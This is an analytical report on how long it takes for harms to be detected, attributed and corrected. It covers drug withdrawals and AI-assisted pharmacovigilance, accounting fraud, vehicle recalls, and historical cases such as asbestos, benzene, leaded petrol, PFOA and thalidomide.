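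Countries can also reach different decisions about the same drug. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, but Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. India didn't withdraw it until 2013. The countries may disagree partly about the evidence, since some researchers have reported, controversially, that the adverse reaction to it is more common in some countries than in others.

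#### After an official warning

Canadian data separate the two waits more directly. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, followed all 528 new drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009 and found that 22 had been withdrawn by October 2013. Eleven of the 22 received a serious safety warning before they were withdrawn. Such a warning shows that the regulator recognized a serious risk, but it requires less proof than a withdrawal and may have concerned a different risk from the one that later ended the drug's sale.

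For these eleven drugs, the median time was 907 days from approval to warning and 329 days from warning to withdrawal. The drugs spent 40 percent of their combined time on the market after the warning, calculated from the dates Lexchin lists for each drug. The share falls to 29 percent without the anti-obesity drug sibutramine, which was withdrawn eight and a half years after its warning. The cholesterol drug cerivastatin was withdrawn 23 days after its warning.

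Lexchin compares these figures with an earlier American study, in which five drugs had a warning before they were withdrawn. The median wait was 1,241 days for the warning and another 1,168 days from warning to withdrawal. The samples are small, and half of the withdrawn Canadian drugs had no warning. Still, in both countries drugs often stayed on sale for a year or more after a danger was officially recognized.

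#### When the manufacturer gives up

The shortest waits come from drugs withdrawn in every country where they were sold. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Worldwide withdrawal of medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found 40 such drugs launched since 1950. The median time from the first report to withdrawal was one year, ranging from 0 to 43 years. Manufacturers alone started 27 of the withdrawals, and regulators alone started 7. In 39 cases, sales ended worldwide within a year of the first withdrawal anywhere.

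A manufacturer can stop selling a drug in every country at once, without a regulator forcing it to. The drugs that manufacturers withdrew within a year may be the ones with the clearest evidence against them, or the ones that earned too little to be worth defending, so they don't show that manufacturers generally act that quickly.

Manufacturers' motives for withdrawing a drug are also hard to establish. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) counted 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. Manufacturers discontinued 88, often without giving an exact reason, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew 78. When European regulators withdrew the antidepressant nefazodone because of liver damage, its manufacturer said it was stopping sales for commercial reasons. A study that leaves out commercial withdrawals may therefore miss some that were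 made for safety reasons.

A drug withdrawn in one country may stay in use in others. Of the 462 withdrawn drugs, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide and 179 were withdrawn in a single country, though Rawson points out that some of the 179 may only have been sold there. The antipsychotic thioridazine was withdrawn in 2005 because it disturbed the heart's rhythm. According to *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* (2019), more than thirty countries still had it on their national essential medicines lists, some of them updated as late as 2016 and 2017.

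### What AI and health records could speed up

Few suspected reactions end in a withdrawal. More often, regulators or researchers announce a signal, meaning evidence that a drug may cause a reaction and should be investigated. The median time from the first report in VigiBase, the WHO's global database, to the announcement of a signal is nine or ten years. When the reports are unusually complete, it is two or three years. This delay belongs to attribution, because someone has already noticed and reported the reaction, and better information appears to shorten it. The typical delay was about twice as long in 2006–2020 as in the two decades before. Part of that increase may be an artifact, because the database was too new in the earlier period to contain long delays.

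Drug companies and regulators now use AI for several steps of this work, including finding duplicate reports and reading free text, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*, a 2025 review. Time savings are easiest to measure in routine tasks. In *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist*, Benaïche, Billaut-Laden and colleagues (2025) timed safety staff at Bayer in France as they wrote to doctors and patients for missing details about suspected reactions. For two months the staff wrote the letters as usual, and for the next two months a language model drafted them. The average time per case fell from 22 minutes to 17, a saving of 23 percent after adjusting for differences between the cases.

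Recipients answered 42 percent of the letters written without the model and 36 percent of those written with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who answered took between two and three days on average in both periods. Saving five minutes makes little difference when replies take days and most letters go unanswered, which is a small example of the limit on speeding up one step.

A more central part of attribution is judging whether a drug caused a reaction. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 55 American case reports containing 337 drug–reaction pairs. The models returned every answer within two minutes. Depending on the model and the instructions, 58 to 80 percent of the answers matched the majority view of three experts. The best-performing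 setup did well on the clear cases but poorly on those the experts called "possible".

Ha and colleagues recommend using the models only to sort cases for human review. Newer models may do better, but the experts also found the task hard. They didn't agree well enough in a first trial and had to discuss how to apply the criteria before trying again. Some of the difficulty comes from information missing from the reports, which reading them faster can't supply. The study didn't time the experts, so it doesn't measure how much time the models save.

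It has been hard to check claims that software can spot a danger early, because most reference lists of known side effects don't say when regulators recognized each one. Software has detected a side effect early only if it found it in data collected before that date. In *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract side effects from 17,763 versions of European drug labels and date when each one appeared. About a quarter of the side effects were added after approval, and the median drug had its first label update about two years after approval.

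*Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (2025) tests whether a statistical method can flag adverse reactions before they appear on American drug labels. It uses 69 drugs whose labels gained new safety information within two years of launch. This selection favors dangers that regulators recognized quickly, but early detection would save the most time on those they recognized slowly.

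Medical records may save more time than reports, because they also include harms that nobody suspected a drug of causing. Doctors rarely suspect a painkiller, for example, when an elderly patient has a heart attack. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used conventional statistics, not AI, to analyse British general practice records for rofecoxib, a painkiller sold from May 1999 to September 2004. The added risk was visible in the first two years of data when patients' use of the drug just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure was compared with their own earlier use, while a comparison with other patients needed three years of data.

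Moslemzadeh and colleagues knew which drug and which harm to look for, but routine monitoring must check thousands of combinations of drug and harm and produces many false alarms. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (2025) describes a pilot study in which reviewers examined about 500 statistical signals from British records and dismissed more than 400 at the first check. Three recent FDA studies of health data found no new signals for the drugs they examined. Of more than 2,400 signals announced between 1986 and 2019, only 2.9 percent were based on epidemiological data, and most of those had first appeared elsewhere.

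Even a perfect search of the records would have shortened only part of rofecoxib's time on the market. The British data could have revealed the risk by about May 2001. Eleven months later, in April 2002, Canada's regulator issued a serious safety warning about the drug, but Canadians could still buy it for another 895 days.

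## Accounting fraud and vehicle defects: delay before and after someone knew

Published reports about a medicine rarely show when its manufacturer first suspected harm. In accounting fraud that date is clear, because the managers who falsify a company's accounts know from the first day. Only the time outsiders take to notice varies. Vehicle defects fall between these two cases, because carmakers don't intend them but do receive complaints and warranty claims that few outsiders see.

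### How long false accounts last

Black and colleagues modeled fraud as a series of chances to get caught and tested their model on enforcement cases of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. They began with 926 cases and kept 300 that had clear dates and complete company data. They left out frauds that began after 2006, because some of those might still have been secret when the data ended in 2012. In the 300 cases, the false accounts covered 7.5 quarters on average. Half of the frauds covered six quarters or fewer, and the longest covered 31, nearly eight years.

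Auditors examine a company's accounts only once a year, and frauds were more likely to end just after an audit. For a typical fraud in its sixth quarter, the hazard rate was 10.3 percent in an ordinary quarter and 14.2 percent in the last quarter of the financial year. It was 33.1 percent if the auditor had approved the annual accounts but added an explanatory paragraph. These paragraphs look harmless and often only mention a change in accounting standards. Large audit firms did no better than small ones, and it made no difference whether the auditor was new to the company.

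Part of the year-end effect may come from how the SEC describes its cases. If it dates a fraud by financial years, the fraud will appear to start in a first quarter and end in a fourth. Dating by financial year wouldn't explain the much larger effect of the explanatory paragraphs, but a company in trouble may attract both a cautious auditor and other people's suspicion.

Financial analysts study companies for investors, and frauds ended sooner if at least one analyst who specialized in the industry followed the company. But each specialist after the first lowered the hazard rate, and with eight it was slightly lower than with none. In the model, extra watchers can add nothing, but here they seem to have made frauds last longer. Black and colleagues suggest that analysts leave the checking to one another or copy one another's opinions.

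Concealment also seems to make frauds last longer. Of the 300 frauds, 57 percent began in the first quarter of the financial year, when the next audit was furthest away, and these lasted over five quarters longer than the rest. Frauds that affected more parts of the accounts also lasted longer. Black and colleagues interpret both the timing and the number of parts affected as signs of planning and effort. The number of parts is weak evidence, because they counted it over the whole fraud, and a longer fraud has more time to spread.

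### After the first public revelation

The misstatement period covers the time before exposure. For the time afterwards, *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014) uses hand-collected public histories of 1,099 cases in which the SEC acted against financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2011. These histories contain 10,415 announcements, articles, lawsuits and rulings, or more than nine per case. The researchers collected them to check four databases commonly used to date fraud, each of which records only one kind of event.

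| First event of its kind | Cases | Median days after first revelation | Middle half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected accounts (GAO database) | 290 | 14 | 0–218 |
| Corrected accounts (Audit Analytics database) | 188 | 66 | 0–310 |
| Shareholders' class action | 346 | 23 | 2–153 |
| SEC accounting enforcement release | 939 | 991 | 594–1,399 |

The published version of Karpoff's *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research* covers 1,243 cases and 12,905 events. It reports that the first event recorded in a database came an average of 109 to 1,008 days after the public first learned of the misconduct, depending on the database. A researcher who dates detection by the SEC's releases would therefore overstate the time to detection by almost three years and understate the later stages by the same amount.

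The software company Computer Associates followed this sequence. From 1998 to 2000 it misreported more than $500 million in revenue, partly by keeping its books open after a quarter ended to count later sales. Employees joked that the last month of each quarter had 35 days. The *New York Times* described the practice on 29 April 2001, citing former employees and analysts, and the company's shares fell 8.8 percent relative to the market in one day. The SEC soon began to investigate. The first corrected accounts came on 9 February 2002, the class action on 25 February 2002, and the SEC's first accounting release on 22 January 2004, 998 days after the article. New information was still coming out in October 2010.

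The responsible firm's name was on the accounts, so detection and much of attribution happened on the same day. It still had to be proved that the accounts were false and who had known. It is harder to say when the harm stopped. If the misreporting ended in 2000, it was over before the article appeared, and everything afterwards concerned compensation and punishment. But a chart in the same paper shows the SEC's violation period running until October 2004, which would put the remedy three and a half years after the exposure.

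#### Quick markets and slow proof

Investors react before fraud is proven. In the cases with share-price data, the price fell by an average of 14.9 percent on the day of the first revelation, compared with only about 4 percent on the day of the SEC's first accounting release. The falls on all the dates in a case add up to about 40 percent on average, so investors still had more to learn after the first day. But a falling share price puts a company under pressure within hours, and it ends part of the harm at once because new buyers no longer pay the inflated price.

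Lawyers are almost as quick. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) explains that when a company's share price drops sharply, specialist law firms file suits and search its financial reports for false statements. Suits filed this early are largely speculative. Of 3,421 class action filings in the database that Karpoff and colleagues checked, only 389 concerned a case in which the SEC also acted against misrepresentation.

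Most of these disputes never reach a finding of fraud. The insurance that companies buy for their executives doesn't pay if a court convicts them, so the parties settle first. Companies that settle with the SEC typically neither admit nor deny its allegations. Many fraud cases therefore have no date on which the fraud was accepted as proven, and the 991 days before the SEC's first release cover attribution and mobilization together.

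That figure may also overstate how slowly the SEC acts. Karpoff and colleagues note that when a company had corrected its accounts or faced a class action, the first regulatory proceeding came within a year of that event in three quarters of cases. This is hard to reconcile with a median of 991 days unless the SEC's first action was often one that its accounting releases don't cover.

### The frauds nobody finds

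All of these cases came to light. To estimate how many go undetected, Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron and about a fifth of large listed US companies. When Enron's fraud came out in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) examined them closely. The clients could not have prepared for this scrutiny because nobody had expected it.

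The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If fraud was equally common in both groups and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's clients, then

$$\text{detection likelihood} = \frac{\text{share of other companies caught}}{\text{share of former Andersen clients caught}}$$

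Suppose 9 in every 100 companies in each group are committing fraud. If all 9 are detected among the former Andersen clients and only 3 among the others, normal scrutiny detects one third of the frauds. The actual ratios were 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors helped to reveal, 0.34 for corrected accounts (excluding clerical errors), 0.47 for securities fraud generally and 0.52 for the SEC's accounting releases. The best estimate, which combines the first two, is 0.33 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45).

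If some fraud stayed hidden even among Andersen's clients, the true detection rate is lower still. It would be higher if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other auditors' clients to begin with. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, including four statistical scores that don't depend on anyone having caught a fraud, and found no sign that they were. A new auditor may still correct borderline entries that the old one had reasonably accepted, which would raise the number of corrections without revealing any fraud. The measure least affected by this problem, fraud that auditors helped to reveal, is based on only 21 cases across both groups.

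Most of the additional frauds would probably have stayed hidden without the extra scrutiny. If it had only exposed them sooner, former Andersen clients should have had fewer discoveries in the following years, but the two groups did not differ significantly between 2004 and 2006. The comparison is imprecise for the more serious measures, with only 46 and 53 cases.

If only a third of frauds ever come to light, the median fraud is never detected. The average of 7.5 quarters covers only frauds that were caught, so it isn't the typical time to detection. For a rough estimate of the difference, suppose that in each quarter a fraud has a constant chance of being exposed and a separate constant chance of ending unnoticed, for example because managers stop. If a third of frauds end in exposure and these last 7.5 quarters on average, the chance of exposure is about 4.4 percent per quarter. A fraud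 that never ended on its own would then run for an average of 22.5 quarters before exposure, three times the recorded figure.

No single group detects most of the frauds that come to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies in an earlier study, which Black and colleagues summarize. They credited employees with 17 percent of detections, short sellers with 14.5 percent, analysts with 13.5 percent, the media and industry regulators with 13 percent each, and auditors with 10.5 percent.

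The public announcements look quite different. In Karpoff and colleagues' 1,099 cases, a whistleblower was the first public source only 19 times, and a newspaper or other third party 50 times. In 572 cases, the first news was the company's own announcement of corrected accounts, an internal investigation or several kinds of bad news at once. The samples differ, but these figures also measure who announced the fraud rather than who uncovered it. An employee or auditor may force a company to investigate, and the public then hears about it from the company. By then, people other than the fraudsters already know, and the records don't show how long they have known.

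### From complaint to recall

A driver whose brakes fail notices at once, unlike an investor who reads false accounts, but it is harder to recognize that scattered failures have a common cause. In the United States this is partly the job of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which collects complaints from drivers and quarterly reports from manufacturers on deaths, injuries and damage. It usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which it asks the manufacturer for information. If that isn't enough, it runs its own engineering tests, and if these confirm a safety defect, it can order a recall.

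Damavandi and Astvansh's *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* covers 628 investigations that NHTSA opened and 577 that it closed between January 2009 and May 2021. The median time from the first related complaint to the opening of an investigation was 567 days, and the longest was nearly 16 years. Investigations then took a median of 212 days. NHTSA became slower at both opening and finishing investigations over the period, although Congress gave it more money in 2015.

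The paper reports two different averages for the wait before an investigation, 937 days in the text and 1,735 in a table. The larger one probably counts each investigation once for every linked complaint. The same table gives an average of 471 linked complaints per investigation, while the dataset's totals imply only 27. If so, the 1,735-day average mainly reflects defects that drew many complaints rather than investigations in general.

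As with medicines, one complaint rarely establishes much, so a long wait after the first isn't necessarily negligent. Manufacturers usually have more evidence of a pattern than the regulator does. On average, when NHTSA opened an investigation, it had received 44 complaints about the problem and the manufacturer had received 222.

Recalls usually begin before NHTSA finishes investigating. Of the 577 closed investigations, 309 led to at least one recall, and in 290 cases the manufacturer started a recall before NHTSA closed the file. Often the manufacturer conceded during the preliminary evaluation, and NHTSA stopped there. As with Gree's dehumidifiers, the firm's concession takes the place of accepted proof. Attribution and mobilization then end on the same day, so the records don't show which of them caused the delay.

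#### What the manufacturers knew

Complaints to NHTSA show only when the regulator could have noticed a defect. In *The Recall Decision Exposed* (2022), Astvansh, Ball and Josefy used manufacturers' written disclosures to find out when the firms knew. They coded 2,120 recalls by 27 carmakers between 2009 and 2018, recording when the firm became aware of the defect, when it decided on a recall and what happened in between. A senior NHTSA official told them that the agency had no such data in a form it could analyze.

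Damavandi and Astvansh linked these dates to their own data. Recalls that resulted from investigations came an average of 579 days after the manufacturer became aware of the problem. The average was 481 days when the investigation was a preliminary evaluation and 785 days when it was an engineering analysis. These recalls were probably slower than recalls in general, because a firm that acts promptly gives the regulator little reason to investigate. Delays varied widely, with a standard deviation of 646 days, so the typical delay may have been much shorter than the average.

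The firms also wrote the disclosures themselves, so a manufacturer that wanted to look prompt could date its awareness from the end of its internal investigation and leave out an engineer's earlier warning.

#### Recalls in clusters

Of 3,117 US vehicle recalls between 1966 and 2013, 73 percent came in clusters, according to a study described by Roddel (2021) in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, with 7.6 recalls following the first. This pattern suggests that some firms waited after confirming a defect, because if they had all acted immediately, one company's recall dates should have little to do with another's.

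According to the study, firms wait for another company to recall first. The first company to recall suffered a share price fall up to 67 percent larger than the falls at companies that followed. This penalty grew with the time since the last cluster of recalls, which gave firms more reason to keep waiting.

Clusters may have other causes. A recall by one carmaker may prompt others to check similar parts, or several carmakers may have bought the same faulty component. In both cases, the later recalls would be signs of faster detection. Chance also produces clusters. The 3,117 recalls averaged one every 5.6 days, while those in an average cluster came about every 4 days, but grouping events that happen close together will produce stretches busier than the average. Chance doesn't explain the larger penalty for the first recall in a cluster, but that recall may involve a more serious defect.

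Even if firms do wait for cover, this explains little of the delay. A firm that waited through an entire average gap and average cluster would wait 50 days, less than a tenth of the 579-day average delay. Kaitlin Wowak, one of the researchers, recommends that NHTSA require firms to report when they first learned of a defect, as the FDA does for drugs and medical devices. Such a rule could shorten longer delays too, as long as someone checks the dates.

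#### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) was slow to recall several models with a faulty ignition switch, but the length of the delay depends on when GM counts as "aware" of the defect. The key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and kept the airbags from inflating. GM's engineers knew by 2005 that the switch could turn off by accident, but the company treated this as an inconvenience to customers, not a safety defect. In 2006 GM began fitting a stronger switch without changing the part number, which later made it harder to see why older cars failed and newer ones didn't. It began recalling the cars in February 2014. In a 2015 agreement with federal prosecutors, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the safety defect to NHTSA from about the spring of 2012.

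Roddel quotes a figure of 124 deaths. GM waited nine years if its internal awareness is dated to 2005, or less than two if it is dated to spring 2012. In 2005 the company had noticed the fault but had not connected it with airbags that failed in crashes, so part of the nine years was slow attribution inside the company, but the delay after spring 2012 is harder to excuse.

NHTSA had some of the evidence, in complaints and crash reports, but did not know about the change to the switch. In 2007 it considered an investigation and decided against one.

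### Where the time goes

In accounting fraud, detection takes the longest if correction means ending the false accounts. The typical detected fraud runs for about a year and a half, and investors react on the day it is exposed. If correction means formal action by the SEC, the stages after exposure take longer, at 991 days compared with roughly 550 for detection. But if we include frauds that never come to light, detection is the longest stage under either definition, and faster courts or regulators would do nothing about most frauds.

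More of the measured delay falls in attribution and mobilization for vehicle defects than for accounting fraud. NHTSA starts to investigate a median of a year and a half after the first complaint, and manufacturers often know more than the complaints reveal. The comparison with fraud is incomplete because the vehicle data begin with the first complaint rather than the first failure. The data also end before owners have had their cars repaired, so they can't show how long enforcement took. Some cases, such as Volkswagen's concealment of its diesel emissions, involve both fraud and vehicle defects.

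The best way to speed up vehicle recalls depends on how manufacturers spent those 579 days. Better analysis of complaints and warranty claims would bring recalls forward if engineers needed the time to find the cause, but not if managers were putting off the recall. Xie found that recall delays depend on when a manufacturer's debt falls due, which suggests that managers were waiting for at least some of that time. The recall dates alone can't show how long they waited.

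## Case histories of mass harm, dated stage by stage

Historians who study a single hazard can often use inspectors' reports, court files and company archives to find out why managers and officials waited and who argued for delay. The European Environment Agency, which supplies environmental information to EU governments, has published two large collections of such histories.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers fourteen hazards, from overfishing to mad cow disease. Each writer had to date the first credible warning and the main responses, and set out the costs and benefits of acting or waiting. The editors wanted conclusions based on "the spirit of the times", not on hindsight. Many of the writers had taken part in the events, so they knew the evidence well but weren't neutral. Peter Infante, who wrote about benzene, had led the first study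 to follow benzene workers over time, and Joe Farman, who wrote about the ozone layer, had helped discover the hole in it. The second collection, from 2013, includes leaded petrol, tobacco and mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan.

In the preface to the European Environment Agency's first collection, the agency's director suggested that a lack of political will had delayed action even more than a lack of trusted information. *In conclusion*, the closing chapter of the second collection, lists several barriers, including short political and financial horizons, unfamiliar technologies, the caution of health and environmental scientists, and vested interests. Mobilization or enforcement should have been the longest stage if the main problem was a lack of political will, and attribution if it was scientific caution.

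### Four slow cases

The asbestos dates below are for Britain, and the dates for the other three cases are mainly for the United States. PFOA is one of the PFAS, a large family of fluorine-based chemicals that hardly break down.

| Event | Asbestos | Benzene | Leaded petrol | PFOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | By the 1890s | By 1897, in Sweden | By 1924, among workers making the additive | Unknown; DuPont began using it in 1951 |
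| First noticing | 1898, a factory inspector | 1897, a medical report | 1924, the workers' deaths | By 1981 inside DuPont; about 2001 outside |
| Accepted proof | 1930 for asbestosis; 1955–1964 for cancers | 1978 for the regulator; 1987 under the Supreme Court's test | 1973, EPA | 2012, a panel of epidemiologists |
| Binding demand | 1931 dust rules; 1999 ban | 1987 workplace limit | 1973 rule | 2005 settlement; 2024 drinking-water limits |
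| Effective remedy | 1980s for new exposure; decades later for deaths | After 1987 | From the late 1970s | 2015 for most US production; water still contaminated |

#### Asbestos

Companies began mining white asbestos in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported lung injuries among people who worked with it. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles. *Asbestos* (Gee and Greenberg, 2001) describes what followed. In 1899 a London doctor saw a 33-year-old patient who said that the other nine people in his workroom had all died. The doctor reported the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories now took more care over dust and that disease was less likely. Nobody investigated the nine deaths. The Factory Department looked into asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and found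 too little evidence to act. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada considered the evidence strong enough to refuse cover to asbestos workers.

In 1930, two inspectors produced the proof that satisfied the British government. They had examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of them and in 66 percent of those employed for twenty years or more. Dust regulations followed within a year. For this disease, attribution took 32 years and mobilization took one. But inspectors brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968, and the regulations covered only parts of the manufacturing process, leaving out insulation workers and others who used asbestos products, often in worse dust.

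Then researchers connected asbestos with cancer. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors had tried to suppress the findings. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma and found that all but two of the patients had earlier been exposed to asbestos, some only by playing on waste dumps as children. Most experts accepted the link by 1964. The British government did not compensate workers for asbestos lung cancer until the 1980s, and then only if they also had asbestosis, whereas Germany had done so in 1943.

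European imports of asbestos peaked in the mid-1970s, a decade after experts had agreed that it causes mesothelioma. A Dutch study cited by Gee and Greenberg estimated that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. If that is right, almost two thirds of the harm there came from delay after the link to mesothelioma was proven.

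#### The American asbestos ban

In 1989 the EPA ordered a phased ban on almost all asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. People still disagree about who was to blame for the ban's failure.

Some blame the industry and the law it relied on. The Toxic Substances Control Act required EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that would adequately protect the public. Companies could therefore defeat a ban without showing that asbestos was safe if EPA had not ruled out every milder option.

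Others blame EPA. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but objected that EPA had compared a total ban with doing nothing and skipped the options in between. EPA had also not properly examined the dangers of substitutes, and it was willing to impose costs of $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives over thirteen years by banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings. It could have started with the products that killed the most people per dollar of sales, and after losing in court it could have come back with a narrower ban.

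Both accounts are partly right, but later events favor the first. If poor arguments had been the only problem, EPA could have argued its next rule better. Instead, it almost stopped using this part of the Act to restrict chemicals already on the market until Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement in 2016. In March 2024, EPA banned the remaining imports and uses of white asbestos, giving some chlorine plants up to twelve years to convert. In June 2025, it told the appeals court that it would reconsider the ban, but in July it said it would defend it. At that point, the ban was in force and the industry's challenge was still pending.

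By then the ban could prevent little of the harm, because most of the reduction the 1989 rule was meant to achieve had already happened. American consumption had fallen from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year, largely because victims sued and customers switched to other materials. Johns Manville, the world's largest asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with the claims.

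#### Benzene

Benzene is a solvent and a component of petrol that damages bone marrow. The long delay in correcting this harm clearly came after it had been proved. According to Infante's chapter in the European Environment Agency's first collection, a Swedish report described the damage in 1897 in women making raincoats. In a 1926 survey of twelve American plants, 32 percent of workers had abnormally few white blood cells. By 1939 several investigators had recommended replacing benzene with other solvents, and doctors had seen poisonings at 25 and even 10 parts per million (ppm). Yet in 1946 an American association of industrial hygienists, whose limits many employers followed, recommended a maximum of 100 ppm. In 1961 Turkish shoemakers switched to benzene because it was cheaper, and an epidemic of leukaemia and other blood diseases followed.

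The evidence that benzene causes leukaemia was mostly case reports until 1977, when Infante and colleagues found five to ten times the normal risk among workers making a rubberized food wrap. Within months, the US workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), tried to cut the benzene exposure limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm by emergency order. It tried again in 1978 with a permanent rule. The American Petroleum Institute challenged both in court, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the permanent rule, holding that OSHA first had to show that the existing limit left workers at significant risk. The agency spent years on the calculations and issued the 1 ppm limit again in 1987.

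There is an unusually direct estimate of the deaths from this delay. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimates that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 will eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra deaths from leukaemia. The range is wide because the three studies behind the estimate differ on how dangerous low doses are. Infante cites a separate estimate of 198 deaths from leukaemia and 77 from multiple myeloma, another blood cancer.

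By 1978 scientists knew that benzene caused leukaemia, but they had less evidence about the risk below 10 ppm. Even the researchers who counted the deaths called the evidence at the time "strong but incomplete". The Supreme Court had raised the standard of proof, so if we apply the deciding body's own standard, some of the nine years counts as attribution. The extra proof didn't change the 1 ppm limit, which OSHA had based on what employers could achieve. OSHA estimated that exposure at that limit would still cause ten extra leukaemia deaths per thousand workers over a working lifetime.

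#### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors (GM) began to promote tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that stopped engines from knocking. The European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards* (2013) includes a history of the product. In 1922 a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect near the ground on busy streets. Thomas Midgley of GM replied that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead, but admitted that nobody had done any experiments. In October 1924 workers at a New Jersey plant making the additive began to hallucinate, and five died. At least six more died at two other plants.

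New York State banned leaded petrol, and the Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. The manufacturers suspended sales while a government committee of scientists studied 252 drivers, garage hands and factory workers. After seven months the committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, but it warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to keep studying the question. The Public Health Service never did, and for the next forty years GM and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, paid for all the research on it.

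Most of that research came from Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who was also a GM corporate officer. He compared men who handled the additive with men doing other jobs in the same plant, found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and harmless. But a comparison group that has also been exposed makes the harm look smaller than it is. Suppose a disease affects 1 in 1,000 people with no added lead, 3 in 1,000 men elsewhere in the plant and 4 in 1,000 men who handle the additive. The handlers' risk is four times what it would be without added lead, but comparing them with their colleagues makes it look only a third higher.

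In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had measured lead in rocks to date the Earth, argued that the lead levels Kehoe called normal were merely typical. Patterson and colleagues showed that people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. The Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute then stopped funding Patterson's work.

Pressure from carmakers finally helped to get lead out of petrol. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that it would fit its cars with catalytic converters, which leaded petrol ruins. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, and its medical staff insisted on a health standard as well, in case someone invented a converter that tolerated lead. Americans' average blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles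 in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

#### PFAS

DuPont used PFOA, which it bought from the chemical company 3M, to make Teflon. Its toxicologists knew by 1961 that the chemical enlarged the livers of laboratory animals. In 1981, after 3M reported eye defects in the offspring of exposed rats, DuPont checked seven babies born to women who worked with Teflon and found that two had eye defects. In 1984 it found PFOA in tap water near its plant in West Virginia but did not tell the residents.

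People outside the companies had only hints of the contamination. In 1975 two university scientists who had found an unexplained fluorine compound in blood bank samples asked 3M whether its products could be the source, but the company did not identify the compound for them. In 1998 3M told EPA that PFOS, a related chemical, was present in the general population's blood. The following year a farmer whose cattle were dying next to a DuPont landfill sued the company. The farmer's lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained DuPont's documents and sent the evidence to EPA in 2001. The companies therefore detected the problem at least twenty years before outsiders did.

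In 2005 a court approved a settlement in which DuPont agreed to filter local water and pay for independent epidemiologists to study about 69,000 residents. Unusually, this binding demand came before the epidemiologists' findings. Seven years later, in 2012, they reported probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. By then, DuPont, 3M and six other companies had agreed with EPA to work toward eliminating PFOA by 2015.

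Enforcement has been quite different for production and for contamination. Average levels of PFOA in Americans' blood fell by more than 70 percent between 2000 and 2018, but the chemical remains in water and soil, and GenX, one of its replacements, has also contaminated rivers. In 2023 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion. EPA set drinking-water limits of 4 parts per trillion for PFOA and PFOS in 2024. In May 2025 it announced plans to extend the deadline for meeting them from 2029 to 2031 and to withdraw the limits for several other PFAS. In January 2026 EU limits on PFAS in drinking water took effect, and France began to ban PFAS in cosmetics, ski wax and most clothing. A much broader EU restriction, which five countries proposed in 2023, was still under evaluation at the start of 2026.

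### Two faster cases

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. Taken early in pregnancy, it caused severe malformations, most visibly missing or shortened limbs, in about 10,000 children worldwide. The pediatrician Widukind Lenz began investigating the malformations in mid-1961 and warned the company in November. Grünenthal withdrew the drug less than two weeks later, after a newspaper reported the suspicion. Nearly all the delay came before anyone connected the injuries with the drug. Enforcement was slower in some countries, including Canada, where pharmacies could sell thalidomide until March 1962.

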